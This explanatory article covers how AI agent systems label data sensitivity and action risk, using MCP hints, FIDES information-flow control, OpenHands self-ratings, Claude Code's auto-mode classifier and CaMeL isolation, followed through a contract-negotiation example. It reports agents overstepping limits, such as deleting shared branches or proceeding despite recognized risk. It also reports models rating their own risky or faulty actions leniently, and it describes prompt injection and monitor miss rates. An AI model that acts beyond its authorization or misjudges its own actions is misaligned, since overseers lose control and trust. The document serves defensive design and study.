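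Even if the maintainers adopt it, a client will have to decide which servers to trust. According to a March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during the review of the existing hints how a client could use one "knowing that it's not trustable". The maintainers compromised by letting each client decide whether to trust a server's hints, based on what it knows about the server. The post distinguishes hints, which help even if some servers get them wrong, from contracts, which are useful only if they are true. It argues that contracts belong in access controls or other enforcement software.

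Whether a client has to trust a sensitivity label depends on what it does with the label. If an unfamiliar server marks a document private, the client can usually accept the label safely, because the worst result is an unnecessary restriction. If the client lifts a restriction because the same server marked a document public, it is relying on the label to be correct.

### What software assumes when there is no label

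In Microsoft's Agent Framework, content that arrives without a label is treated as trusted and public, which Microsoft considers safe for data that the developer controls. Output from an unlabeled tool is treated as untrusted and public. Microsoft calls the tool setting secure by default because a tool the developer forgot to label "fails closed rather than open".

That description fits the integrity label but not the confidentiality label. An attacker who plants instructions in an unlabeled web page gains nothing from the developer's omission, because the framework treats the page as untrusted and can block actions the page might have influenced. But forgetting a confidentiality label removes protection, because the framework defaults to "public", the least restrictive of its three levels.

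Suppose the law firm's developer connects the contract agent to a document store and forgets to label the store's output. The manufacturer's draft then arrives labeled untrusted and public by default. When the agent tries to email the draft to the supplier with a tool that accepts only public data, the confidentiality check lets it through. The "untrusted" label might still stop the email if the developer has blocked the email tool from acting on untrusted data. But an agent that answers incoming mail has to send messages after reading what strangers wrote, so its developer may well have removed that restriction, in which case neither check would keep the ceiling price from the supplier.

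A plausible reason for making "public" the default is that if every unlabeled result counted as private, one weather lookup could stop an agent from posting publicly for the rest of the session, and developers might turn the whole feature off. Developers who handle other companies' contracts have good reason to change the default, which takes a single setting. Microsoft also plans stricter declarations for individual tools.

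Other designs are more cautious. Kim and colleagues, several of whom work at Microsoft, let the user choose the default label for unlabeled files. In their example, these files are labeled untrusted and readable only by the user. If Flowsh loses track of which files a command has opened, it applies the strictest label available. They acknowledge that overly strict labels can trigger needless approval requests, which is one reason they store labels with files.

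*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that marks unlabeled tool output "Unknown" and lets the agent keep working with it. When the agent attempts something that depends on the missing label, such as sending the data to an outsider, the system uses an approved lookup or classifier to determine the label. The administrator sets a limit in advance on how permissive that label can be. If no approved method can determine the label, the system blocks the action. With the system's protections on, no attack succeeded in 1,320 test runs, and the system retained between 64.2% and 91% of its utility. These results are for the whole design and don't isolate the effect of "Unknown".

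This is close to the US rule for employees without classification authority. Microsoft's "public" default is closer to the presumption against secrecy that authorized officials follow, but the software applies it without anyone looking at the document.

Defaults at the two ends of a connection can also combine badly. In *Add ifc label for issue_read tool*, GitHub developer gokhanarkan (2026) describes how GitHub's server labels the bug reports and comments it returns. If the server can't find out who has access to a private repository, it narrows the label to the repository's owner. If it can't find out whether the repository is private, it sends no label, to avoid sending a wrong one. That is reasonable for the sender, but a client that treated unlabeled output as public would then treat a private bug report as public because a lookup had failed. The server could instead report the failure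 to the client with a label that means "unknown".

### How a label travels

MCP messages have a general-purpose metadata field, which Microsoft uses to send labels with both requests and results. A label can cover a whole message or one part of it. In Microsoft's example, an agent asks to post in a Teams channel. The request as a whole is labeled public, but the label on the post's text lists two permitted readers. If untrusted data may have influenced the request, the policy checks the channel's members against that list and requires the user's approval before anyone else can see the text. A gateway can add labels for servers that don't support them. Clients that don't support labels ignore them, so old software keeps working, but the sender can't assume that the recipient has read them.

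Computer networks have carried sensitivity labels for decades. RFC 1108, an internet specification that Stephen Kent wrote in 1991, defines labels for the US Department of Defense to put on individual packets of data. One byte of the label gives the classification level. The codes for Top Secret, Secret, Confidential and Unclassified differ from one another in at least four of their eight bits, so an error in a single bit can't turn Secret into Unclassified. Other bits indicate which authorities' protection rules apply.

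RFC 5570, from 2009, defines a similar label for IPv6, the newer version of the internet protocol. It adds a number identifying the scheme the sender used to choose the level, since level 3 in one organization may not correspond to level 3 in another. Similarly, the manufacturer and the law firm may mean different things by "confidential".

NATO uses two standards for labeling data. STANAG 4774 defines the label, including the security policy it belongs to, the classification and any further categories. It also allows alternative labels, so a sender can state the equivalent under another organization's policy. STANAG 4778 defines how to bind a label to the data it describes, if necessary with a digital signature that would show if someone had moved the label to a different file. Under a similar arrangement, the manufacturer could send the draft with its own label and the law firm's nearest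 equivalent, so the contract agent wouldn't have to guess how to translate the label.

A receiver can also limit which labels it accepts from a given connection. Under RFC 1108, an administrator sets a minimum and maximum level for each network port, and the system rejects packets outside that range. The administrator can require a label on every packet or choose an implicit label for packets that arrive without one. A default tied to the sender is usually more informative than one default for all data. The law firm could treat unlabeled data from the manufacturer's connection as confidential, because clients mostly send it confidential material, and unlabeled data from a public court website as public. It could also reject labels for material it isn't equipped to protect.

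A permitted range catches only labels that are implausible for the connection. If the law firm accepts anything from "public" to "confidential" and the purchasing agent marks the draft "public", the label passes even if the draft is confidential. RFC 5570 restricts its labels to networks that are "both trusted and trustworthy". Two companies on the open internet would have trouble meeting that condition.

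*MCPS* (Sharif, 2026), an Internet-Draft from March 2026, proposes wrapping MCP messages in a security layer. An Internet-Draft is a proposed specification that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, and it has no official standing. The layer would give each agent a cryptographic identity, sign every message, detect changes to tool definitions and prevent anyone from replaying an old message. If the purchasing agent put a label inside a signed message, the law firm could verify that the label came from the holder of that agent's key and that nobody had altered it on the way.

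The signature would be just as valid on a wrong label. The manufacturer's purchasing agent could sign a "public" label on a draft that contains the ceiling price, and the law firm's software would confirm that the agent had applied that label. That may help in a later dispute. A newer version of Sharif's draft has a section on non-repudiation (preventing a sender from later denying that it sent a message) and a registry of trust levels. The proposal's four main parts do not include a vocabulary for how confidential data is.

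The A2A protocol, which the purchasing agent and the contract agent would use to talk to each other, leaves similar gaps. Companies can put a label in the optional metadata fields of a message or its parts, and they can define extensions to the protocol. An agent can make an extension compulsory, so the law firm could refuse requests from callers that don't send labels. Companies can also sign the card that describes an agent, but that signature doesn't cover the labels on later messages. The manufacturer and the law firm would have to agree for themselves on what the labels mean, what to assume if one is missing and what the contract agent must do when it receives one.

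### When the receiver ignores the label

An agreement like that still depends on the receiver's software working. From January 2026, Microsoft 365 Copilot summarized emails that users had labeled confidential, even though their organizations had set policies to keep Copilot from using those emails. The emails were labeled correctly, but Microsoft found that a code error let Copilot's chat feature pick up messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. It began rolling out a fix in early February.

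Microsoft said that nobody had gained access to anything they weren't already authorized to see, because the messages were in the users' own mailboxes. The harm was therefore probably small compared with a leak to outsiders. But the organizations had relied on the labels to keep this material out of an AI system, and the labels failed to do that for several weeks.

A similar error in the contract agent could be more serious, because the agent sends its output to the other side of the negotiation. It would also be harder for the manufacturer to find. The manufacturer could audit every label it had sent and find no mistake, because the error would be in software that only the law firm can inspect.

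## Assigning the task-risk label

A lawyer can label the draft contract before any agent touches it, but the email to the supplier doesn't exist until the contract agent writes it and calls a tool to send it. Someone can label the tool in advance, without knowing what agents will use it for, or label the action just before it happens. Current software uses both methods. The label may come from the tool's provider, the model that is about to act, or a second model that checks the first.

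### Hints from the tool's provider

A server that offers tools through MCP can attach four yes-or-no hints to each one:

| Hint | What "yes" means | Default |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing | No |
| destructiveHint | Its changes may destroy something, not only add to it | Yes |
| idempotentHint | Repeating the same call is safe | No |
| openWorldHint | It deals with outside systems or people | Yes |

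Model Context Protocol's maintainers deliberately chose cautious defaults. A client that follows them assumes an unlabeled tool can make destructive changes and interact with external entities, whereas Microsoft's framework assumes unlabeled data is public.

Under the specification, clients should distrust hints from any server they don't already trust, since a server can claim that a tool only reads files when it actually deletes them. Basil Hosmer argued in the review that clients should ignore every hint from an untrusted server, even a tool's display title, but the review ended with each client deciding how far to trust a hint.

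Applying Hosmer's rule to approval prompts would lose very little. As with data labels, a client has to trust a hint only if it lifts a restriction, and an unlabeled tool already counts as destructive by default.

That argument works only if clients apply the defaults, and most don't. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced what happens to an ordinary tool call in 41 popular open-source programs that connect models to MCP tools. By default, 32 had no approval step. Seven asked the user before ordinary calls, though Microsoft's code editor VS Code exempted tools marked read-only. One used an AI classifier. Leaving the classifier aside, a destructive hint made a difference only in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex CLI.

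Many tools have no hints. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, queried servers in the official MCP registry in July 2026 and collected the hints on 98,291 tools. Nearly three quarters of the tools had at least one hint, but a single publisher supplied 45% of them and filled in all four hints on every tool. Without that publisher, 47.2% of tools had none. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found that 58.8% of tools had no hints in a sample of 2,766. Each server in that sample had hints on either all of its tools or none, so whether a tool has a hint probably depends more on the developer's habits than on how dangerous the tool is.

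The destructive hint, which indicates whether a tool's changes are destructive, appears on 65.8% of the tools in the larger collection, but it has no meaning for read-only tools. Just 12.9% of tools both change something and have the hint.

Even accurate hints would describe the contract agent's email tool poorly. The maintainers advise developers to set the destructive hint to "no" for operations that only add something. Sending an email adds a message and deletes nothing, so a provider could honestly choose "no" for an action that nobody can undo. Trofimov and Novikov point out that no hint covers whether a later action can reverse an effect. In their example, a travel agent with a budget of €1,500 books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time, then has to cancel. It can cancel the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable. Both booking tools could have had identical hints.

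Server and client developers also tend to leave confirmation to each other. Yao and colleagues estimate that 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation step on the server (95% confidence interval, 82% to 95%). The developer of one mapping server turned its confirmation off by default, reasoning that clients would ask. When the researchers paired a sample of destructive tools with the 25 full applications in their study, 60.7% of the pairs had no enforced approval on either side.

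If every application asked the user about any tool without a reassuring hint, that share would fall to 5.4%. But users would see many more prompts, and people who see that many tend to stop reading them. Among harmless tools that looked dangerous, the share of pairs that interrupt the user would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. These figures count combinations of software, not actual calls, and assume default settings, which companies can change.

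### A rating from the model that acts

The same hint applies to every use of a tool, whether the tool is sending a lunch invitation or a contract. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, instead has the model rate the risk of each call it makes.

*Security*, in the OpenHands documentation, gives the example of a command that deletes a folder of temporary files. Before the model acts, the software adds a required security_risk field to the description of every tool that isn't read-only. The model then writes the call with the command, "rm -rf /tmp/cache", and a rating, here HIGH. The software removes the rating from the call and stores it with the action. A component called the security analyzer returns the stored rating without querying a model again, and a confirmation policy compares it with a threshold.

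The policy's default threshold is HIGH, so this command meets it. According to *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (2025), the agent then pauses until the user approves or rejects the action. If the model had written MEDIUM, the command would have run immediately. By default, the agent also pauses when the rating is UNKNOWN, which is more cautious than treating a missing rating as low.

This adds almost no work, because the model produces the rating in the same step as the command. The model also knows the details of the call and the task that led to it, which the tool's provider never did. But the levels depend more on the type of operation than on its consequences. The documentation gives file deletion as an example of HIGH, although losing a temporary cache rarely matters, and calls to outside services as an example of MEDIUM. If the contract agent's email counts as such a call, it would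 be rated MEDIUM and sent without anyone approving it.

The defaults also take effect only if a developer turns the system on. OpenHands' *Security & Action Confirmation* tells developers to configure both the analyzer and the confirmation policy, because setting up the analyzer alone doesn't change when the agent asks for confirmation. Yao and colleagues list the OpenHands application among those with no approval step by default.

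OpenHands' developers have since added analyzers that don't depend on a model's judgment because, according to the guide, someone can manipulate the model. One looks for known dangerous patterns in a command, and another applies fixed rules to combinations of actions, such as downloading a program and running it straight away. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes how OpenHands can combine several analyzers. It uses a stricter-label rule for danger, in which the highest rating prevails and an analyzer that breaks counts as HIGH. So if the model rates a command LOW and the pattern check rates it HIGH, the user gets a prompt.

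### A rating from a separate classifier

Auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, gives the decision to a classifier that doesn't rely on the agent's own account of its actions. The classifier allows or blocks an action and doesn't grade its danger. Routine steps such as reading files skip it. Anthropic has published several error rates, the first three in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and the last two in August 2026:

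| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Missed 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | Missed 5.7% |
| 1,053 dangerous commands from the study of human testers | Missed 11% |
| Attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company | Missed 7%, down from 12% before improvements |

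The 17% matters most for ordinary use, because those actions came from an agent trying to be helpful in real sessions. It's also the least precise figure, because it is based on only 52 cases. The true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. Apollo's attacks were deliberately hard, so Anthropic cautions against reading the 7% as a rate for real traffic.

Anthropic's figures also show that reducing false alarms can increase misses. A fast first check blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the 52 excessive ones. Adding a slower second check of whatever the first one flagged cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Anthropic accepted the extra misses for programmers who would otherwise turn approval off. A law firm that sends contracts to the other side of a negotiation might prefer the fast check's settings, since a false alarm would cause only a short delay.

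The human testers clicking through prompts in the August study missed most of the same dangerous commands, so the classifier did far better on that test. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

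### How well a model judges its own action

OpenHands' original design depends on a model judging its own actions about as well as it judges anyone else's. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models rated code changes and other actions on a scale from 0 to 10. In the baseline condition, the action appeared in a fresh conversation, as something the user had supplied. In the other conditions, the model rated the action either in the same response that produced it or in the next turn, after the user asked for a rating.

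For code, the researchers could check the ratings against the truth by running each project's tests. They reported AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct change gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect separation would give 1. The rater scored 0.99 when it saw the code in a fresh context, 0.89 when it rated the code in the same response in which it wrote it, and 0.92 when it rated the code in the next turn.

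The bias mostly inflated the ratings of faulty code, where a reviewer's accuracy matters most. Stating who had written the code made little difference. The ratings shifted when the code appeared in the model's own part of the conversation, and in the coding tests this happened mainly when the model had actually written it. When one model rated another's code in the same conversational format, AUROC stayed at 0.99. A developer who tests a self-rating system on a fixed set of examples could therefore miss the bias.

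Models also judged dangerous actions more leniently when they had taken those actions earlier in the same conversation. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve an insecure change it had written when the change appeared in its own turn as when it appeared in a fresh conversation. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing confidential documents at 9 or 10 in a fresh context but at 0 when it had just sent them. Reversals in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

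Several differences limit how directly these numbers apply to a system like OpenHands. The AUROC figures are for judging whether code works, not whether an action is dangerous. The exchanges were short, most of the dangerous behavior was artificially induced, and the models date from 2024 and 2025. OpenHands also asks for the rating before the action runs, although the same-response condition is a close match. A simple remedy is to show the action to a model in a new conversation, but that requires the extra model call that OpenHands' design avoids.

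### Recognizing a risk and acting on it

An agent may also recognize a danger and go ahead anyway. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports three tests built from 328 simulated cases. Given a general description of a risky action, every model recognized the danger more than 98% of the time. Given the full record of an agent taking that action, the models recognized the danger 78% of the time on average. When the models had to continue the task themselves, none acted safely in more than 26% of cases.

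The last figure overstates how reckless the agents were, because the researchers built the tests from cases in which agents had already done something risky and required a perfect safety score to pass. The models also date from 2023 to early 2025. The researchers' test of a remedy is more informative. Having a second copy of the same model review each proposed action, using a simplified description of the situation, raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safe rate from 18.3% to 79.6%. Much of the benefit of a separate rater may therefore come from having a model that only reviews, even if it is no more capable than the agent.

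*SEAM* (2026), a November test of agents that operate a computer through its screen, found the same gap. Agents identified harm when asked and then confirmed the harmful action while working. They answered "stop" in 29% to 45% of harmful tasks when the fact that made the action harmful was on the current screen, but in only 2% to 14% when they had read it in an email several screens earlier. If the contract agent learned from a morning email that the manufacturer's lawyers had suspended the negotiation, it might not take that into account when it sent the amendment in the afternoon.

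*AURA-Eval* (2026) found that agents acted more safely when their reasoning explicitly assessed a risk. Even then, about half the actions of one small older model, Llama 3.1 8B, were unsafe. A required rating like OpenHands' might help because it prompts the assessment at the right moment and lets the software, not the model, decide whether to stop, but none of these studies tested that.

### How far outside raters agree

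Having someone else assign the rating removes the self-rating bias but doesn't guarantee consistent ratings. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval*, had three AI systems rate 6,108 tools on a five-point scale from "safe" to "critical". Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.86 for a collection of tools with standardized descriptions and 0.52 for a more varied one. In the varied collection, all three systems gave the same rating to fewer than half the tools.

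A human expert then rated 150 of the tools without seeing the final labels and matched them exactly 60% of the time. After correction for chance, with larger disagreements counting for more, agreement was only 0.36. The widest gaps mostly involved tools whose descriptions were vague about how they used personal, financial or health data, and the expert rated those as riskier. Agreement was much weaker than in the earlier study of 80 tools, where OpenAI's o1 matched human labels almost perfectly. The two studies used different tools and scales, so a high score on one collection may not carry over to another.

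Yao and colleagues found a similar pattern when two AI models read the tools' source code. The models agreed on what confirmation step the code contained for 95% of tools, but on whether the tool was destructive for only 89%. Corrected for chance, the gap widens, with agreement of 0.93 on the confirmation step and 0.70 on destructiveness. Two people who checked a sample disagreed with the AI labels in five cases, and in all five the AI had labeled an action destructive that they considered reversible or harmless. These reviewers therefore found the AI raters too cautious, whereas the reviewer in the other study found the AI raters there not cautious enough.

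Raters seem to agree more on facts than on severity. Two companies would probably find it easier to agree on whether an email leaves the firm, can be recalled or commits the sender to anything than on whether it rates a "4" for severity.

### What the action is for

Those facts don't include the purpose of the request. Testing a server for weaknesses is ordinary work if the owner has commissioned it and an attack if not. If the purchasing agent asks the contract agent to bring a delivery date forward by a month, the contract agent can't tell whether the manufacturer has agreed to the change or the purchasing agent has misread a note. The evidence is in the manufacturer's records and in what the purchasing manager knows. Even if nobody deliberately misreports it, the contract agent gets this information only secondhand.

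Auto mode seems to be worse at judging permission than at recognizing danger. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. In one case from the company's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are parallel versions of a project's code. The agent started deleting branches on a shared server, although the user may have meant only the local copies. Under Anthropic's rule, anything the agent chooses for itself is unauthorized until the user says otherwise.

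Delegation hides this distinction from the agent receiving the task. When Claude Code's main agent gives part of a job to a subagent, the instruction arrives where a user's request would normally be, so the task looks fully authorized to the subagent. Anthropic therefore runs its classifier before the hand-off, when it can still distinguish the agent's choice from the user's request, and again when the results come back. The contract agent is in the subagent's position, but the manufacturer's software is what has access to the manager's original request, so the manufacturer would have to run an equivalent check before the request leaves the company.

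Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, covers approvals passed on secondhand. If an agent relays a person's approval but lacks the authority to give it, Claude should treat the message as a report of an approval, not as the approval itself. Claude should check consequential approvals against other information, especially when the action is harmful or irrevocable. Authority can't expand as agents pass a task down a chain. The purchasing agent could therefore ask for a summary as a user, but it couldn't supply an approval that only the purchasing manager may give.

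The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, took a related position. By default, instructions inside tool outputs or quoted text had no authority, so a model could use them as information but didn't have to follow them. Under either approach, the sentence "the manager has approved this email" shouldn't be enough to lower the email's task-risk label. The contract agent would need a way to reach the manager, or a record of the approval from a system the manager controls.

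For some sensitive work, AI companies verify the user in advance. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program let security professionals apply for fewer restrictions on legitimate cybersecurity work. This gives the company better evidence than a claim made in a request. But the company verifies a person or organization, not each task, and a verified tester can still name the wrong server by mistake. If the tester's agent hands a job to another company's agent, the second company must decide whether to rely on a check it didn't do.

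### What else the session can reach

A tool's danger also depends on the agent's other tools. A tool that searches email is fairly harmless if the agent can only report back to the mailbox's owner. Software developer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three capabilities that together make data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. The contract agent has all three if it can read the draft, open the supplier's messages and send email.

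Three companies might provide those tools, each with accurate hints and no knowledge of the other two. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol conclude that the risk comes from the session as a whole, not from any single server. The software running the session can best detect the combination, and it could require approval for outgoing messages once the agent has read something from outside. The open-world hint helps a little, and SEP-1913 would add more specific markers.

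Dangerous combinations are hard to count automatically. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) examined pairs of "skills", packages of instructions that extend what an agent can do. Automatic rules flagged 22.25% of pairs as risky in combination. After people reviewed a sample of 200 flags, the estimate fell to about 4% of all pairs, or roughly 8,567. A system that blocked every flagged pair would block more than four harmless pairs for each risky one.

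Some providers now label capabilities or destinations as well as tools. OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels* warn users about certain connections to apps and the web, because the industry hasn't fully solved their security problems. Anthropic's classifier checks whether code is going to a public, private or trusted location, because an upload that is routine in one place can be a leak in another.

The purchasing agent can't make that kind of assessment when it sends its request, because it doesn't know which tools the contract agent has or what the contract agent will have read by the time it sends the email. The purchasing agent could state facts that will still hold later, such as that the amendment commits the manufacturer and that the manager hasn't yet approved it. The law firm's software would have to assess the remaining risk immediately before the contract agent sends the email, and again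 if that agent opened another message from the supplier first.

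## Working out the label of a result

When the contract agent writes its email to the supplier, the email has no label yet. It may draw on the draft contract, a web page and the manufacturer's price records, each with its own label. Information-flow control derives the email's label from the labels of these sources, using rules that date from the 1970s.

### A lattice of labels

Dorothy Denning published the general model in 1976. Each piece of data has a security class, and the order of the classes determines where the data may go. For example, information may flow from a Confidential file into a Secret one, but not the reverse. Some classes have no order between them, such as the labels on two halves of a customer's record that go to different partner companies.

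The model can still combine such labels, because any two must have a join, the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. They must also have a meet, the most restrictive label that is no more restrictive than either. An ordered set with these properties is a lattice.

The best-known rules for moving data around a lattice come from two reports from the MITRE Corporation, a US research organization. D. Elliott Bell and Leonard La Padula's 1973 report covered confidentiality. Under the Bell-LaPadula rule, sensitive data may flow only to destinations authorized to receive it. K. J. Biba's 1977 report covered integrity, with a rule that lets data flow from more trusted places to less trusted ones. Biba's rule would let a company put a verified invoice into a folder of rumors, but not use a rumor to decide whom to pay.

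Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, a design for agents that remember earlier requests, write both rules as one operation. If two inputs have confidentiality labels c₁ and c₂ and integrity labels i₁ and i₂, anything derived from both gets this label:

(c₁, i₁) ⊔ (c₂, i₂) = (c₁ ⊔ c₂, i₁ ⊓ i₂)

Here ⊔ is the join and ⊓ is the meet, so the result is at least as confidential as each input and no more trusted than either. Data with the label (c, i) may flow to a destination with the label (c′, i′) only if c ⊑ c′ and i′ ⊑ i, where "a ⊑ b" means that b ranks at least as high as a. The condition on c is the Bell-LaPadula rule, and the condition on i is Biba's.

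If the confidentiality label is a list of permitted readers, the join of two labels contains only the readers on both lists. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) gives the example of one document that A, B and C may read and another that B, C and D may read. Only B and C may read text based on both, so the combined label is stricter than either original. The stricter-label rule can't settle this case because neither original label is stricter than the other.

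### Whether the email may go

Suppose the manufacturer has followed the US practice of moving sensitive material into a separate file, so the draft contains only clauses that the supplier may read. The ceiling price and the rival supplier's quotation are in an internal price list, which the law firm may use for advice. The contract agent also reads a public web page about steel prices.

| Input | Permitted readers | Integrity |
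|---|---|---|
| Draft contract | Manager, law firm, supplier | Trusted |
| Public web page | Everyone | Untrusted |
| Internal price list | Manager, finance director, law firm | Trusted |
| Email based on all three | Manager, law firm | Untrusted |

Only the manager and the law firm are on all three lists of readers, so only they may read the result. The web page makes the result untrusted. The email may not be sent to the supplier, because the supplier is not a permitted reader.

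Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, describe two policies that software can check at this point. Under "permitted flow", every recipient must be a permitted reader of the data. Under "trusted action", the agent must have decided to act without any influence from untrusted data. A company can require both policies or accept either one, and the choice matters for the email:

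| What the email draws on | Supplier may read it | Trusted | Sent if both policies must hold | Sent if either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Draft and web page | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Draft and price list | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| All three | No | No | No | No |

Kolluri and colleagues accept either policy for tools that send data out. They reason that if no untrusted text has reached the agent, no attacker can have caused the disclosure, so the user presumably wanted it. This is a form of robust declassification. It works against attackers, but the third row shows that it would let the agent send the ceiling price to the supplier if it misunderstood its instructions. A manufacturer that worries about mistakes as well as attacks should always enforce permitted flow on this email.

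### How FIDES applies the rule to an agent

Costa and colleagues designed FIDES, the labeling feature that Microsoft later added to its Agent Framework. Besides the labels on individual messages and tool results, FIDES keeps a running label for the agent's context, which is everything the model has read so far in the session. Whenever the model reads something new, the running label becomes the join of its old value and the new item's label.

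The contract agent's session would start with the manager's request, which FIDES treats by default as trusted and public. Opening the draft limits the permitted readers to the manager, the law firm and the supplier. Reading the web page leaves the permitted readers unchanged but makes the context untrusted. Opening the price list then removes the supplier from the permitted readers.

When the model proposes to send the email, FIDES gives the running label to the proposed call and to every argument the model has written. FIDES can't be more selective, because nobody can reliably trace which parts of its context a language model has used. Before the tool runs, ordinary program code compares the label with the email tool's policy. If the check fails, the code blocks the call and tells the model, which can try something else. For example, the agent could still send its summary to the manager,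 because the manager is a permitted reader.

The check is ordinary code, so an instruction hidden in the web page can't change its outcome. In this kind of attack, called prompt injection, someone plants instructions in text that an agent will read, hoping the model will follow them.

FIDES tracks what a message contains, but the agent's choices can also reveal information. Suppose the supplier offers a part at €95, then €96, then €97, and the contract agent accepts everything up to the ceiling. No reply contains the ceiling price, yet the supplier can work it out from the first refusal. Costa and colleagues acknowledge this gap and argue that closing it would mean banning almost every publicly visible action once an agent has read a secret.

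Girrens and Wang do track such choices. In their design, a step that runs only if a condition holds inherits the label of the data in that condition. The contract agent's "yes" and "no" would both become as confidential as the price list, so the software would block both. A company can't negotiate if its replies are blocked, so someone with authority over the ceiling would have to allow them to go out.

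### Why labels become too strict

The running label can only become more restrictive during a session. Once the contract agent has read the price list, the permitted-flow policy stops it from proposing a meeting time to the supplier, even if the message contains nothing from the list. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem (2026)*, a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, calls the end state "label explosion", where every piece of data carries every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything.

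Costa and colleagues measured the effect on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 simulated tasks in office work, travel, banking and the messaging app Slack. Averaged over the four areas, an agent using GPT-4o, a model from 2024, completed 84% of tasks without any checks and 42% with a running label and policy checks. Completion fell most in Slack, from 93.3% to 20.0%. It did not fall in travel, because many travel tasks use tools that the policies allow in an untrusted context.

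One method for making labels more precise looks for the smallest part of the context that would produce a similar answer, regenerates the answer from that part alone, and uses only that part's label. The position paper still describes tracking labels through a language model as an open problem, so most working systems try to keep data with restrictive labels out of the main model's context.

### Isolating untrusted text in a separate model

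In 2023, Simon Willison proposed doing this with two models. The main model plans the work and can call tools. A second, quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools, so instructions hidden in the text can't make it send or delete anything.

FIDES stores a tool result in a named variable if reading the result would make the running label more restrictive. The main model gets the variable's name and can pass it to another tool without reading the contents. For example, if the supplier sends a long message that includes a new delivery date, the contract agent could ask the quarantined model to extract the date into a second variable, then insert that variable into the amended contract. The main model's context stays trusted because it never reads the message.

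The date remains untrusted, because passing text through another model doesn't make it trustworthy. An attacker who controls the message can still supply a false date or cause the quarantined model to return an empty summary, but can't change the agent's plan. A company that cares whether the date is correct would need a stricter policy on that argument.

Sometimes the agent's next step depends on the contents. The contract agent, for example, may need to know whether the supplier wants a change. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model to a yes-or-no answer and include that restriction in the label. A policy can then let the main model act on the answer, because one bit is too small to carry an attacker's instructions, although the answer can still be wrong.

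CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, separates the two models more strictly. As *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the main model turns the user's request into a short program before anything untrusted arrives. An interpreter runs the program, calls the quarantined model when the program needs to extract something from a text, and records the sources and permitted readers of every value. Before each tool call, a policy written in Python checks those records and allows or denies the call.

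CaMeL's main model can't revise its plan after reading a result, whereas an agent using FIDES can open a variable and accept a more restrictive running label. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole program before the first tool runs. Their software can reject a plan that lacks a required approval step and report what is missing to the model, so the agent doesn't spend an hour on a task that a policy will block at the end.

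### Tasks completed and attacks blocked

With isolation and policy checks, FIDES completed 50% of AgentDojo tasks on average with GPT-4o, compared with 42% for the running label alone. With o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, the gap grew to 16 percentage points. No attack succeeded against FIDES once the researchers excluded cases that the benchmark scored incorrectly, while 152 succeeded against the unprotected GPT-4o agent. Isolation without policy checks still let 21 attacks succeed, because the agent sometimes opened a variable and followed the instructions in it.

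Much of the remaining loss is deliberate. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and act on its contents, such as by paying a bill, and a policy against acting on untrusted text must block such tasks. Costa and colleagues found that the right steps depend on the contents of the data in about 43% of the banking and Slack tasks, but in only 5% of the office tasks. A company can therefore expect the loss to vary greatly with the kind of work.

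CaMeL's results vary too. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) cites a completion rate of 67% on AgentDojo. *SecureClaw* (2026) adapted the published code for its own comparison, in which CaMeL blocked all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks (30%), while the paper's own system completed 59. Some of the gap between CaMeL's two completion rates may come from the models and the adaptation.

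Other 2026 tests suggest that the choice of policy matters as much as the tracking. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems (2026)* tested two policies in the same software on AgentDojo. The agent completed 33.2% of ordinary tasks under the FIDES policy and 62.5% under a policy based on where each piece of data came from. With only the benchmark's built-in defense, which offers no comparable guarantee, it completed 83.7%.

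A design without isolation is also possible. The system in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents (2026)* completed about as many tasks as CaMeL without separating the planner from the rest of the agent. It blocked every attack except one, in which the agent booked the right hotel but quoted a planted review that recommended another. The policy allowed public reviews to reach the user, so the labels had worked as intended.

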